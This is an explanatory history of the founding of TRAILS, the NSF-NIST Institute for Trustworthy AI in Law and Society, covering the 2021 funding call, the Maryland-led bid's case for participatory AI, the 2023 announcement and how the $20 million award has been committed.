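# The founding of TRAILS, the NSF-NIST Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society

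## What the federal competition asked for

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, or TRAILS, is a university research institute in the United States that studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems worthy of the public's trust. The University of Maryland leads it in partnership with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. A federal award of about $20 million over five years funds the institute.

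Two federal agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fund TRAILS. NSF funds basic research across science and engineering, mostly at universities, and chooses projects by open competition. NIST is the government's measurement and standards agency. TRAILS won its funding through the National AI Research Institutes, an NSF-led programme that supports groups of universities and other organisations working together on AI for four to five years.

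### The programme before 2021

Part of the push for such institutes came from researchers. In 2018 and 2019 the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computing researchers set long-range agendas, gathered more than 100 people to write a twenty-year roadmap for AI research. They recommended creating a set of national AI research centres, according to the introductory note to NSF (2020), the announcement of the first institutes. The roadmap came out in August 2019 and NSF opened its first competition only two months later, so the roadmap was probably not the only influence. NSF pointed to the federal government's 2019 strategic plan for AI research, whose first objective was long-term investment. James Donlon, who runs the programme at NSF, explains in AI Magazine's *NSF's National AI Institutes* (2024) that AI needed larger sums over longer periods than ordinary federal grants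 or corporate research usually provide.

NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), the first call for proposals, listed trustworthy AI first among its six themes. NSF described it mainly as a set of properties a system should have. The system should work reliably, even under deliberate attack, and explain its conclusions in terms its users can understand. It should not leak personal data from its training set or show socially harmful bias. NSF also wanted any institute on the theme to include some study of governance and ethics.

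The University of Oklahoma leads the resulting institute, which studies trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography. HPCwire listed it among the seven institutes announced in August 2020, five from NSF and two from the Department of Agriculture. Its researchers work on trust in one setting, the prediction of weather and coastal hazards.

NSF then dropped Trustworthy AI for one round, and its *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2020) listed eight other themes. That call brought in Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel as funders, and for the first time NSF limited how many bids one organisation could lead. It produced eleven more institutes in 2021, for a combined $220 million. Being listed as a theme did not guarantee an award, since the seven research areas NSF listed for those eleven institutes leave out biology, one of the call's eight themes.

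### Themes, money and limits

The TRAILS team answered the third call, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), posted on 8 October 2021 as NSF 22-502. Every bid had to take one of six themes as its main focus. Trustworthy AI returned as a theme, and NIST, absent from the first two rounds, joined as a partner.

| Theme | Awards planned | Partner sharing the cost |
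|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligent Agents for Next-Generation Cybersecurity | 1 | Department of Homeland Security, IBM |
| 2. Neural and Cognitive Foundations of AI | 1 | Department of Defense |
| 3. AI for Climate-Smart Agriculture and Forestry | 1 | Department of Agriculture (pays in full) |
| 4. AI for Decision Making | 1 | None named |
| 5. Trustworthy AI | 1 | NIST |
| 6. AI-Augmented Learning | 2 | Department of Education |

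NSF planned to make seven awards and budgeted $140 million, enough to fund all seven at the $20 million maximum. Each award would be worth $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, and NSF could return a proposal outside that range without review. NSF also prohibited voluntary cost sharing, so universities could not strengthen a bid by offering their own money.

No organisation could lead more than two bids across all six themes. If an organisation submitted more, NSF would accept the first two to arrive and return the others without review. A university with several strong AI groups therefore had to decide which of them would lead bids, though the rest could join bids led by other institutions. Each researcher could be senior personnel on only one bid.

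The awards would be cooperative agreements, under which the agency stays more involved than it does with an ordinary grant. NSF made each year's support depend on a satisfactory annual review, so the announced total is what the agencies intend to spend over the life of the award. The obligation, which is the amount the government has legally committed so far, may be much less.

### How NSF planned to choose

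NSF had deliberately slowed the competition. In the second round, teams had a little over three months between the call and the deadline for full proposals. In the third, they had seven months, during which they also had to complete a compulsory first stage.

That first stage was a preliminary proposal, due on 14 January 2022. It consisted of a one-page summary, up to six pages of description, references and the researchers' biographical sketches, with no budget. Teams had to say which limitations of current AI they meant to overcome and who would do the work. NSF would reply in mid-February, either encouraging or discouraging a full proposal. A discouraged team could still submit one, provided it had completed the preliminary stage. NSF said this stage was meant to improve the full proposals and to save people from writing ones that had little chance.

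Full proposals were due on 13 May 2022. The lead institution submitted a single document for the whole group, with up to 25 pages of description, a budget for each of five years and a one-page ethics plan. It also named a principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project and answers to the funder. A panel would review the proposals, and NSF could add individual reviews from other experts if needed.

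NSF would invite some of the teams to a reverse site visit, in which applicants go before the funder's reviewers instead of hosting them, in this case by video. It planned to send invitations between 10 and 28 October 2022 and hold the interviews between 28 November and 22 December. An NSF programme officer would then weigh the reviewers' advice and make a recommendation to a division director. NSF expected to notify the unsuccessful teams and announce the winners in about April 2023, for a start on 1 June.

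That schedule put eleven months between the full proposal and the decision. NSF usually aims for six months, with more time for large or complicated proposals. It warned that the dates were for planning only and might change.

Reviewers had five criteria to apply. Two of them govern every NSF proposal: intellectual merit, which is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, the potential to benefit society. NSF added three for this competition:

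- how well the institute would advance foundational AI;
- how well its use-inspired research would both advance AI and drive progress in some field, industry or area of social need;
- whether it could have a lasting strategic effect beyond its research results, for instance by training people, mixing disciplines and drawing in new institutions.

The first two of these additions depend on a distinction used throughout the programme. NSF defines foundational research as the search for theory and methods that do not depend on any particular application. Use-inspired research is also basic research, but it is done within a real field of use, whose problems shape the science. NSF avoided the word "applied" because it did not want to fund the use of known techniques in new settings. It hoped that general methods would give researchers in a field a starting point, and that their results would in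 turn become general methods.

The requirement for foundational AI research was perhaps the most awkward of NSF's requirements for a bid about law and society. NSF had strengthened it since the previous round and warned that proposals without "a clear plan to achieve ambitious advances in foundational AI research" would probably not qualify. Proposals had to explain what an institute would add to knowledge of how thought and intelligent behaviour work and how to build them into machines. A study of how a city council should oversee an algorithm does not obviously do that. But NSF's definition of AI research included explainable and trustworthy AI, the validation of systems, and how human and technical factors together shape a system's effects. A team would have to argue that its work on trust was foundational, and this definition gave it grounds to do so.

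NSF attached no weights to the five criteria. The call is good evidence of the rules and of what the funders hoped to support, but it does not show how reviewers judged the Maryland bid. NSF discloses little about that; it treats reviews as confidential and sends the principal investigator copies with the reviewers' names removed. The call dates from October 2021, before teams competed under the theme, so it also cannot show how many entered.

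### The Trustworthy AI theme

NSF wanted work on both trust, which is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness, which is whether the system merits that trust. People can trust a bad system or refuse to rely on a sound one. NSF's goal was systems that merit trust and also have it, both from their users and from the other people they affect.

The competition required every bid on the theme to address three dimensions. The first, foundations of trust and trustworthiness, starts with the question of what makes an AI system trustworthy. NSF compared AI systems with cars and electric lighting, which people trust because they are predictable and governed by measurable standards, and because most users know the common faults and whom to call about the others. NSF argued that as AI systems grow more complex, people's requirements for them become more like their requirements for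 other people, such as acting responsibly, legally and in the user's interest. NSF wanted research that closely combined theory, formal frameworks and empirical studies of users.

The second dimension was building trustworthy systems. Beyond reliability, NSF wanted systems that are transparent and accountable, and that can estimate their own competence in a given situation. They should recognise when they lack the expertise to succeed and tell users in good time. They should also withstand unexpected events and data designed to fool them. The criteria also covered how systems are built, including the development team's expertise and "broad and equitable stakeholder involvement". That last phrase left room for participatory AI, the practice of involving the people an AI system affects in its design, development, deployment and oversight.

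The third covered ethical and societal considerations. Systems should respect the values and autonomy of the people they affect and fit those people's existing institutions. NSF noted that this is hard when a single deployment reaches groups with different beliefs, traditions and ways of communicating, and called for technologists to work with social scientists. It also acknowledged that this side of AI design was "relatively underdeveloped".

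Ethical and societal considerations were now one of the theme's three required parts, whereas the 2019 version had treated governance and ethics as a component to include alongside the technical work. NSF also required proposals to integrate the three parts. Research on the foundations of trust had to provide the framework for building and managing systems, with social questions considered throughout, and the work as a whole had to draw on at least one real domain where AI strongly affects people's lives.

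NSF opened the theme with the observation that "the ability to measure and ensure AI trustworthiness is limited", and it wanted sound measurement established in all three dimensions of the work. It had already written a very similar sentence into the 2019 theme, before NIST, whose business is measurement, became a partner. In 2021 NSF added practical detail, asking the institute to play "a major role" in developing measures, benchmarks, testbeds and certification methods. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, repeated the point about limited measurement in nearly the same words when NIST welcomed the new institute in 2023.

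NIST wanted a research partner. The joint work might cover benchmarks and metrics for evaluation, and best practices for building, buying, deploying and evaluating AI systems. NIST would also welcome help in choosing grand challenge problems, meaning hard problems for the whole field to work on, and in assembling data sets for them. Bidders were expected to collaborate closely with NIST, but NSF left the form of collaboration open and asked for "creative plans" for engaging with NIST. NSF did not state how much of the cost NIST would pay.

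Bidders had to plan a partnership with NIST, but their proposals could not include agency employees as personnel or collaborators, or provide money to them. A team therefore could not strengthen its case by naming NIST scientists who had agreed to take part. Teams unsure whether their ideas fitted the theme could ask NIST, because the call listed a NIST employee, Tim McBride, as one of three contacts for such questions.

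The rule kept some distance between NIST, as co-funder, and the competitors, but NIST still had a part in the selection. Agencies that contributed money could observe the reviews, and NSF could share the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with them, without the reviewers' names. NSF would consult these agencies on the final selection but kept final authority over awards. For the Trustworthy AI theme, NIST would transfer its contribution to NSF, which would make and manage the award. NIST could pay for its own staff to join the research only after the award was made, and only if the winning institute wanted this.

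## How the bid was made and what it argued

The University of Maryland had already lost one bid for an AI institute when NSF posted the 2021 call. In the month TRAILS launched, Castillo (2023) interviewed Hal Daumé III, the Maryland computer science professor who became its principal investigator and director, for *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI’s Trustworthiness*. Daumé's recollections are the main source for how the winning bid came about.

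### From a rejected bid to a joint one

Daumé recalled that NSF had turned down an idea Maryland proposed "a few years ago." A year later he thought another attempt would be far too much work. In the third year he was still undecided when David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington University, suggested that they propose something together with Morgan State University, a historically Black university in Baltimore.

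Castillo gives neither a date nor a theme for the rejected bid, but the three years match the programme's first three competitions. If they correspond, NSF would have rejected a Maryland proposal in the round that opened in 2019, and Daumé would have sat out the second round, which had a deadline in December 2020 and did not include Trustworthy AI as a theme. This is only an inference, and even if it is right, the subject of the rejected bid is unknown, because NSF's first call had several other themes and a planning track that took ideas from across AI research. It is therefore unclear whether TRAILS grew out of the rejected idea.

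According to Daumé, the partners came together before deciding what their bid would argue, and then settled on participation in AI. They had probably done so by mid-January 2022, when preliminary proposals were due.

The Maryland group found its unifying idea after it had found its partners. This was partly salesmanship, but NSF had made such an idea almost compulsory. It wanted bids on this theme to offer "a coherent, unifying framework", and it had revised the call to stress that an institute should be more than the sum of its parts. The group included machine learning researchers, a specialist in data governance and people who study education and human judgment, and it needed a claim that all of them could work on. Participation was a good candidate because it involves bringing the public in, building systems that respond to what people want, testing whether people understand the results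 and working out what the rules should be.

The word had a second use. NSF strongly encouraged institutes to include organisations that help with "broadening participation", its term for bringing under-represented groups into science and engineering. This differs from giving people a say in the systems that affect them. A student from a poor neighbourhood can become an AI researcher without the neighbourhood gaining any influence over the software its police use. The TRAILS team planned to do both, and Morgan State could contribute to both. In the launch announcement, the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Daumé said the team would rely heavily on Morgan State's leadership in community-based research. It is unknown whether Broniatowski had NSF's wording in mind when he proposed the partnership.

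The bid reached the reverse site visit, which took place in late 2022 if NSF kept to its timetable. Castillo describes a daylong event for which the team received questions in advance. Daumé remembered it as "one of the more intense four or five hours of my life", in which the team had to persuade the reviewers to give it $20 million and every remark seemed to matter.

Daumé also thought NSF funded an institute, rather than a set of smaller grants, because it expected the whole to be worth more than its parts and to outlast the five years of funding. He believed NSF cared so much about whether the team worked well together because some of the plans would fail and the members would need to recover in a way they could all accept. This account is plausible and closely matches NSF's published language. It explains why NSF funds institutes, but not why the reviewers preferred this bid to its rivals,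 which a winning applicant is not well placed to know.

### The case for participation

The award abstract, the short public summary of the project, preserves the bid's argument in outline. Two versions of the abstract, slightly different in wording but alike in substance, appear in *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a page from the University of Maryland's College of Information, and in a page of the same title on HigherGov, a website that compiles federal award records.

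The team argued that AI systems can make people more capable and productive and help with complex problems. But developers build them through opaque processes, and the results are hard to understand, which weakens public trust. The systems also cause harm, particularly to communities that had no part in developing them, which weakens trust further. The team expected this lack of trustworthiness to slow the adoption of AI. It concluded that developers must involve the groups that a system could help or harm.

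The team therefore aimed to find ways of changing how developers design AI, so that communities could make informed choices about whether to adopt it. It also aimed to produce best practices for industry and government that would encourage innovation while keeping communities "safe, engaged, and informed". The team planned to involve people ranging from schoolchildren to congressional staff and ask them about their concerns and expectations.

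The argument is weakest in its step from exclusion to harm. Excluded communities may well suffer most from bad systems, but this alone does not show that including them would have prevented the harm. A community might be both excluded and harmed because it has little money or political influence, and a place in a design workshop would not give it more of either.

Daumé has given two reasons for thinking that inclusion would help. In *Hal Daumé III Navigates the Risks and Ethical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated University of Maryland profile, he said that making society safer with AI requires understanding the risks first, "by engaging with the people most impacted by the technology". The argument is that people on the receiving end of a system notice failures that its builders miss. He gave the second reason on launch day, in Technical.ly's *With NSF support, a group of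 tech and policy experts teamed up*. AI research had traditionally centred on systems that run almost entirely on their own, he said, but now that such systems touch people's lives, there is a "big question" of whether the values built into them match those of the people they affect. Engineers can't answer that question without finding out what those people value.

The team's prediction about adoption blurs the difference between trust and trustworthiness. An unreliable system can spread quickly if its users think well of it. Daumé addressed this in the University of Maryland's launch announcement, saying that people often "overtrust" AI by relying on it for things it fundamentally cannot do, and that they or their organisations may give up power to systems that do not act in their interest. They can also "undertrust" it and avoid tools that would have helped them. The aim given in the announcement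 was therefore to make people's trust match how trustworthy the systems are.

That is a better goal than increasing trust, and a more demanding one. If a hospital's diagnostic tool performs badly for some group of patients, an institute that takes the goal seriously should want those patients and their doctors to trust the tool less until it is fixed, which would rightly slow adoption. The abstract doesn't discuss such a case. Its emphasis on adoption is probably partly due to the funder, since NSF had opened its description of the theme by calling trustworthiness "key to accelerating its acceptance and adoption".

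At launch the institute also had a stronger version of the argument. According to its mission statement, quoted by Castillo, TRAILS researchers believe "there is no trust or accountability in AI systems without participation of diverse stakeholders". Taken literally, this makes participation necessary for trust. NSF's own comparison with cars and electric lighting counts against it, because most people trust both and very few helped design either. The natural reply is that software that ranks news or advises a judge, unlike a lamp, makes judgements about people, and reliability alone does not settle whether those judgements are acceptable. This reply works for systems that embody contested values, but it is much less convincing for, say, a program that predicts when a pump will fail.

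### Four thrusts and two fields of use

The team divided the research into four thrusts, each aimed at part of the process by which people develop and use AI systems.

Most of the proposed work on participation was in the social values thrust. Its researchers would run participatory design with diverse communities so that systems would reflect the values of the community and other interested parties. They expected this to change the development process itself. By the launch, the University of Maryland was calling this thrust participatory AI and contrasting it with technology controlled by a few experts or driven only by profit.

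Technical design covers the algorithms. In the abstract, the team promises methods that promote transparency and trust, tools that make systems more robust, and ways to help users and developers understand how a system operates. The launch announcement added that the new machine learning algorithms should reflect the values and interests of the relevant stakeholders. The technical researchers would therefore need findings from the social values thrust to know what to build for. Translating what people say in a workshop into something an algorithm can optimise is a hard research problem, and the abstract does not explain how the team would do it.

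Research on socio-technical perceptions would examine how people make sense of AI. Researchers would use experiments and techniques from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits and attitudes, to develop new measures of how interpretable and explainable a system is. Broniatowski, who leads this work, told Technical.ly that researchers already had algorithms and metrics meant to make AI more transparent, but that there had been little evaluation of whether they worked. He thought the field lacked people with a deep understanding of human psychology to do the measuring. His team would bring in users and test what the metrics mean to them.

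This may be the easiest part of the plan to test. Suppose a system shows a loan applicant the three factors that counted most against the application. A computer scientist can check that the list is accurate, but a study with applicants is needed to find out whether they understand it and whether it helps them tell a sound decision from a faulty one. An explanation that raises confidence in both kinds of decision equally makes people more trusting without making their trust more accurate.

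The governance thrust would document and analyse how institutions govern data and the technologies underlying AI, as a basis for regulating platforms and technology. According to the University of Maryland, ethnographers, who study groups by observing them closely, would also analyse TRAILS itself and its partner organisations to record how technical choices affect governance. For example, engineers may treat the choice of which data to keep as a question of storage, but that choice may determine what an outside auditor can later check.

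For its fields of use the team chose information dissemination systems, such as social media platforms, and energy-intensive systems, with autonomous systems as the example. The second label is rather obscure. Castillo reports three kinds of application instead of two:

- systems that spread or produce information, including social media feeds, ChatGPT and translation apps;
- physical systems such as civilian quadcopter drones, with less attention to humanoid robots;
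- large infrastructure, such as energy grids in which AI decides when to save power and how to restore it quickly in an emergency.

The drones and the grids seem to be specific examples of the energy-intensive category. A grid is a good test for participation because any plan for restoring power has to put some neighbourhoods ahead of others. Neither field is law in the sense of courts and legal practice, despite the institute's name. The institute addresses law mainly through its governance thrust.

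### How the thrusts match the call

The four thrusts do not map neatly onto the three dimensions that NSF required, but each has a closest match.

| TRAILS thrust | Closest dimension in the call | What the bid added |
|---|---|---|
| Social values | Ethical and societal considerations | Made participation a subject of research and the idea linking the whole institute |
| Technical design | Building trustworthy systems | Tied the algorithms to values gathered from stakeholders |
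| Socio-technical perceptions | Foundations of trust and trustworthiness | Proposed to test existing transparency measures on people, with methods from psychology |
| Governance | Ethical and societal considerations | Took in the regulation of platforms, and made the institute itself an object of study |

The bid's largest addition was its emphasis on participation. NSF had mentioned stakeholder involvement in parentheses, as one of several good development practices. The bid treated the lack of it as the main reason AI is untrustworthy and proposed more of it as the main remedy.

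The proposal went less far beyond the call on governance. NSF wanted principles and policies to inform the technology, and the TRAILS team proposed to study the policies themselves and contribute to regulation. In the call, NSF did not ask researchers to observe their own institute.

The abstract covers less technical material than NSF's call. It mentions robustness and "scientific theories", but not formal methods or systems that can judge their own competence, both of which NSF had asked for. This is weak evidence of a gap in the bid, since the abstract summarizes a far longer proposal in a few paragraphs.

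The same caution applies to the requirement for foundational AI research. The abstract uses the word "foundational" only to describe education. Technical design is the obvious place for such research, and a good theory of how people come to trust machines might also qualify under NSF's broad definition of AI. The team won, so it must have satisfied NSF on this point, but the abstract does not show how.

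### Whether participation would change who decides

A familiar objection to participatory design is that taking part does not necessarily give people power. A company can hold workshops, collect opinions and then do what it had already planned, gaining a better reputation from the time participants gave. For example, a social media platform could invite users to discuss how it ranks posts, then keep ranking them by how much advertising they sell. This would make its process more participatory without making its users better off.

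Token participation ought to worry an institute devoted to trust more than most, because it can produce the overtrust that Daumé warned about. People who hear that a company consulted the community may trust its product more, whether or not the consultation changed anything.

The TRAILS plan has some answers. Castillo reports that the team believes people should take part at every stage, from the initial idea through building, evaluation and deployment to governance. Someone who joins at the first stage can question whether a system should exist, which is much harder once it is finished. The plan also aims for informed choice about adoption, which implies that a community may decline. The user studies could show if a consultation raised trust without improving the system, and the ethnographers could notice if researchers kept asking communities for advice and ignoring it.

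Daumé also told Technical.ly that it is "great to work with" firms like Google, Microsoft and Facebook, but that their voices "get heard loudly already". He hoped to build a network of smaller companies and public bodies that AI strongly affects.

These safeguards protect against carelessness but do less to give communities power. In both versions of the abstract, the team promises to elicit people's concerns, learn from them, educate them and recruit them, and to "empower" people whom mainstream AI has marginalised. Neither version gives communities a vote on research priorities, control of a budget or the right to stop a project, and neither commits anyone to act on what the ethnographers find. The full proposal may have been more specific. The problem is harder outside the institute. Castillo describes methods meant to let organisations run participatory design without TRAILS's help, but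 an organisation could use them and still keep every decision for itself.

Another difficulty is that the team wanted AI to reflect the values of "community and interested parties", and these may conflict. A platform's owners are an interested party too, and residents may also disagree among themselves about whether drones should fly over their streets. Participation usefully brings such conflicts into the open, but someone still has to settle them. The question of how to do so fits most naturally under the governance thrust, though the abstract does not include it. It is even harder to answer for a product like ChatGPT, which has users all over the world and no single community to invite.

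TRAILS has since put less emphasis on marginalised communities when describing itself. In 2023 the University of Maryland expected the institute to move AI towards a practice driven by ethics, human rights and input from "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized". When TRAILS (2025) announced a round of small research grants in July 2025, it used a similar sentence but replaced the mention of these communities with encouraging innovation and competitiveness through science focused on "human rights and human flourishing". It still described its work as participatory research, which it expected to "increase trust in AI" over time. That is a simpler aim than the one Daumé set out at the launch, when he warned about too much trust as well as too little.

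## The May 2023 announcement and the money

NSF announced the winners of the competition on 4 May 2023, slightly later than the April date it had estimated in the call. It put the investment at $140 million for seven institutes, the amount it had budgeted in October 2021. The new institutes joined 18 from the first two rounds, bringing the total to 25. NSF said that it and its partners had invested close to half a billion dollars in the network.

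| Institute | Lead university | Subject | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | Maryland | Trustworthy AI | NSF, NIST |
| ACTION | California, Santa Barbara | AI agents for cybersecurity | NSF, Department of Homeland Security, IBM |
| AI-CLIMATE | Minnesota Twin Cities | Climate-smart farming and forestry | Department of Agriculture |
| ARNI | Columbia | Links between AI and the science of the brain | NSF, Department of Defense |
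| AI-SDM | Carnegie Mellon | Decisions in disasters and public health | NSF |
| INVITE | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Classroom AI that supports persistence, resilience and collaboration | NSF, Department of Education |
| AI4ExceptionalEd | Buffalo | Speech and language screening for children | NSF, Department of Education |

Part of the $140 million came from funders other than NSF. The Department of Agriculture is the sole funder of AI-CLIMATE, and five of the other six institutes have at least one funder besides NSF. NSF named no partner for the sixth, AI-SDM. *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), a yearly report from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, treats NSF as the default funder.

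NSF had already announced one of the institutes, AI4ExceptionalEd, in January 2023, because the call for proposals set an earlier timetable for bids about learners with disabilities. The other six were new on 4 May. Since no award could exceed $20 million, their awards could total at most $120 million.

### The White House package

The White House listed the institutes first among three new measures in a fact sheet it issued the same day. The fact sheet included a funding amount only for the institutes.

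The second measure was a public test of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to let outsiders examine their models that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Scale AI, a company that prepares and evaluates data for AI developers, would supply the testing platform. The White House expected thousands of people to take part and wanted them to explore how well the models fitted its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, two sets of principles the government had recently published.

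Third, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, would publish draft guidance that summer on the agencies' own use of AI. The public could comment before the office finalized it.

Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials also met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that day. The White House wanted to stress that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them.

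TRAILS works on the subject closest to the theme of the package, but the White House did not mention it by name. It listed the new institutes' fields as climate, agriculture, energy, public health, education and cybersecurity, and used "trustworthy" to describe the AI that all of them should produce. The Washington Times (2023) shortened the list to climate change, agriculture and public health. NSF gave the subject more prominence in its own announcement, where it listed trustworthy AI first, although it had been the fifth of six themes in the call.

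### Whether ChatGPT prompted the institutes

OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the institutes could easily look like the government's answer to it. The Washington Times presented the whole package as an attempt to contain the hazards of AI and reported that pressure on the White House had grown as the chatbot became popular. The University of Maryland also encouraged the association. It promised in its press release to educate the public. Ventsias (2023) described that public as increasingly fascinated by applications like ChatGPT in the version for the university's news site, *UMD to Lead New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law*.

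The dates don't support this. NSF published the call, with its six themes and $140 million budget, almost fourteen months before ChatGPT came out. Full proposals were due more than six months before the release, and NSF planned to choose finalists one month before it. NSF also planned for the institute on learners with disabilities to start work on 1 January 2023, so it must have all but chosen AI4ExceptionalEd by the time ChatGPT came out.

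Researchers had asked for the institutes in the 2019 roadmap, partly to keep the United States competitive, according to the Computing Community Consortium's 2021 blog post *National Science Foundation accepting proposals for new set of National Artificial Intelligence*. Congress then wrote the institutes into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That law, passed well before the public had AI chatbots, requires the institutes to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI research, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

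ChatGPT could still have affected the last stage of the competition. If NSF kept to its timetable, it held the interviews just as large numbers of people were first trying the chatbot, and made its final choices after that. Reviewers may have favored a team that had ideas about such systems. But NSF had planned roughly one award for each theme, so ChatGPT is more likely to have influenced which team won the Trustworthy AI award than whether NSF made one.

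The alarm probably did affect how people presented the result. The TRAILS team had cited social media platforms in its award abstract, and by the month of the launch it was also citing ChatGPT. The White House had seven institutes ready to announce when it needed to be seen acting on AI. The public test of generative models looks much more like a response to the alarm, since it dealt with products that people were already using.

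### The terms of the award

NSF made the award to the University of Maryland, College Park as cooperative agreement 2229885, according to HigherGov. Its planned term is 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028.

NSF said in the call that each agreement would specify the institute's work, the duties of the university and NSF, and a funding schedule. The institute's leaders had to hold a planning retreat within 90 days. The annual review covers research, education, broadening participation and knowledge transfer. NSF can visit the institute or call in its leaders, bring in outside evaluators and let partner agencies such as NIST take part.

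Even after a good review, the next year's support depends on whether money is available, which is ultimately up to Congress. A missing annual report can also delay the next instalment.

### What the government has committed

NSF has been committing the $20 million in stages, beginning with an obligation of $2.25 million, about 11% of the announced total. An undated project page from the University of Maryland's College of Information lists $7,626,273 as awarded to date. A HigherGov record last modified on 10 September 2025 lists $17,190,049 in obligations.

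By then, less than halfway through the five years, NSF had committed 86% of the money. At the programme's average of $4 million a year, three annual instalments would have totalled only $12 million. It is unclear why NSF committed the TRAILS money faster, but uneven payments are common in the programme. The Department of Agriculture budgeted $8 million for AI-CLIMATE in 2023, planned nothing for 2024 and requested $4 million for 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

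As of September 2025, NSF had yet to commit about $2.8 million of the announced sum. That figure is more than a year old, and NSF may have committed more since. A newer total would appear in NSF's public award database or USAspending, the Treasury's record of federal spending.

The $17.2 million is the amount obligated to TRAILS, not the amount spent. A university draws on an obligation as it pays salaries and other costs, which can take years. If NSF ended the award early, it could withdraw money that the university had not yet used.

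### Whose money it is

The institute's founders and funders have described the source of the $20 million differently. The University of Maryland's launch release called it an award from NSF and listed NIST among the organisations giving "more support" to the institute. George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* did the same. But NSF's announcement that day described TRAILS as funded by a partnership between the two agencies, and NIST's notice used the same words. TRAILS credited both agencies when it announced a round of seed grants in July 2025, as did Ventsias (2026) in an August 2026 article on the next round.

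Both versions are defensible because NIST's contribution passes through NSF, and HigherGov lists NSF offices as both the awarding and the funding office. The universities credited the award to NSF, which made it, while later accounts also named NIST, which helped pay for it. The later wording is more informative, because someone who read only the universities' releases could think NIST was a research collaborator that had contributed no money.

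Neither agency said in its announcement how much of the $20 million came from NIST, and the figure does not appear to be public.

Federal budget figures give a rough idea of NIST's contribution. NITRD, the government's programme for coordinating research on information technology, lists what each agency puts into the NSF-led institutes as a whole. NIST put in $2 million for the 2022 fiscal year, which ended that September, and $3 million for 2023. The White House requested another $10 million for 2024.

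The first two amounts may well have been for TRAILS, since NIST had not joined the earlier rounds and TRAILS is the only institute in the 2023 group that it co-funds. If so, NIST had set aside $5 million for TRAILS by September 2023, a quarter of the announced total. This is a guess, because NITRD does not break the figures down by institute. The $10 million is an even less reliable guide to TRAILS funding, because it was only a request and some of it could have been for other institutes, since NIST was also a partner in NSF's next call.

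### Small beside industry

The sums were tiny compared with what companies were spending on AI. In January 2023 Microsoft had announced an investment in OpenAI that news organisations put at $10 billion. That is about 70 times the maximum for all seven institutes combined, and 500 times the TRAILS award. TRAILS would have about $4 million a year for researchers at four universities, and some of that would go on overheads and seed grants. If the government wanted universities to keep up with the companies building AI, this funding was not nearly enough.

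The institutes are a small part of federal AI research too. NITRD put non-defence spending on AI research at about $2.9 billion for 2023, and the institutes' share at $91.9 million, or roughly 3%. The National Science and Technology Council later estimated that agencies had invested $118.5 million in the institutes in 2023 and $69 million in 2024. The White House had requested $110.1 million for 2024, so the programme seems to have received much less than planned in the year after TRAILS started.

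NSF argues that the institutes do work that companies have less reason to do, such as training students and doing basic research that may not produce useful results for many years. In its next call, NSF described them as a cornerstone of the federal commitment to long-term research. It also cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. The commission saw the institutes as a key part of a "bold, sustained federal push" to expand research funding. This partly supports the critics, because the commission wanted the institutes as one part of a much larger effort.

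When NSF announced another $100 million for five institutes and a central hub in 2025, it cited results from existing institutes. It said that work on diffusion models, a technique for generating images, by an institute led by the University of Texas at Austin was now used in popular commercial systems. It also said that AI tools and lessons from an institute led by the University of Colorado Boulder had benefited more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators. NSF picked these examples to promote its own programme, and they don't show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. But the first suggests that a university institute can influence an industry with vastly more money, since companies can build on methods that academics publish.

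Having less money than industry is a smaller problem for TRAILS than it would be for an institute that wanted to train the most powerful models. Workshops with communities, experiments on how people read explanations and studies of regulation mostly need researchers' time, and $4 million a year buys a fair amount of that. Money is a bigger problem for benchmarks and certification methods, the part of the job NIST cares about most. These soon go out of date unless someone keeps testing new systems, and the people who can do that work can earn far more at an AI company.

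TRAILS could seek a second award before its agreement ends in May 2028, though NSF has not promised it any funding beyond that date. Three institutes from the first group received new awards after their first five years. They were among the five institutes in NSF's 2025 announcement, and the other two brought the network to 29, according to AIVO, its central hub.

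## Setting up the institute at Maryland

TRAILS has its administrative home at the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), which provides staff and technical support. Daumé and the two other Maryland professors who led research thrusts all had appointments at UMIACS when TRAILS launched. Being based at UMIACS probably made the start easier, since TRAILS did not need to set up its own office before hiring people and paying its partners.

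### Who leads what

Maryland and George Washington University lead two thrusts each. The University of Maryland's launch announcement named Katie Shilton to lead the work on participatory AI. Shilton studies ethics and sociotechnical systems, which include both technology and the people and organisations around it. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist, leads the work on algorithms. At George Washington, Broniatowski leads the research on how people make sense of AI, and Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor of international affairs who specialises in data governance, leads the governance thrust. *Research*, an undated overview from TRAILS, still lists all four in these roles.

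Goldstein's algorithms are supposed to reflect what Shilton's participants value, so it helps that the two share a campus.

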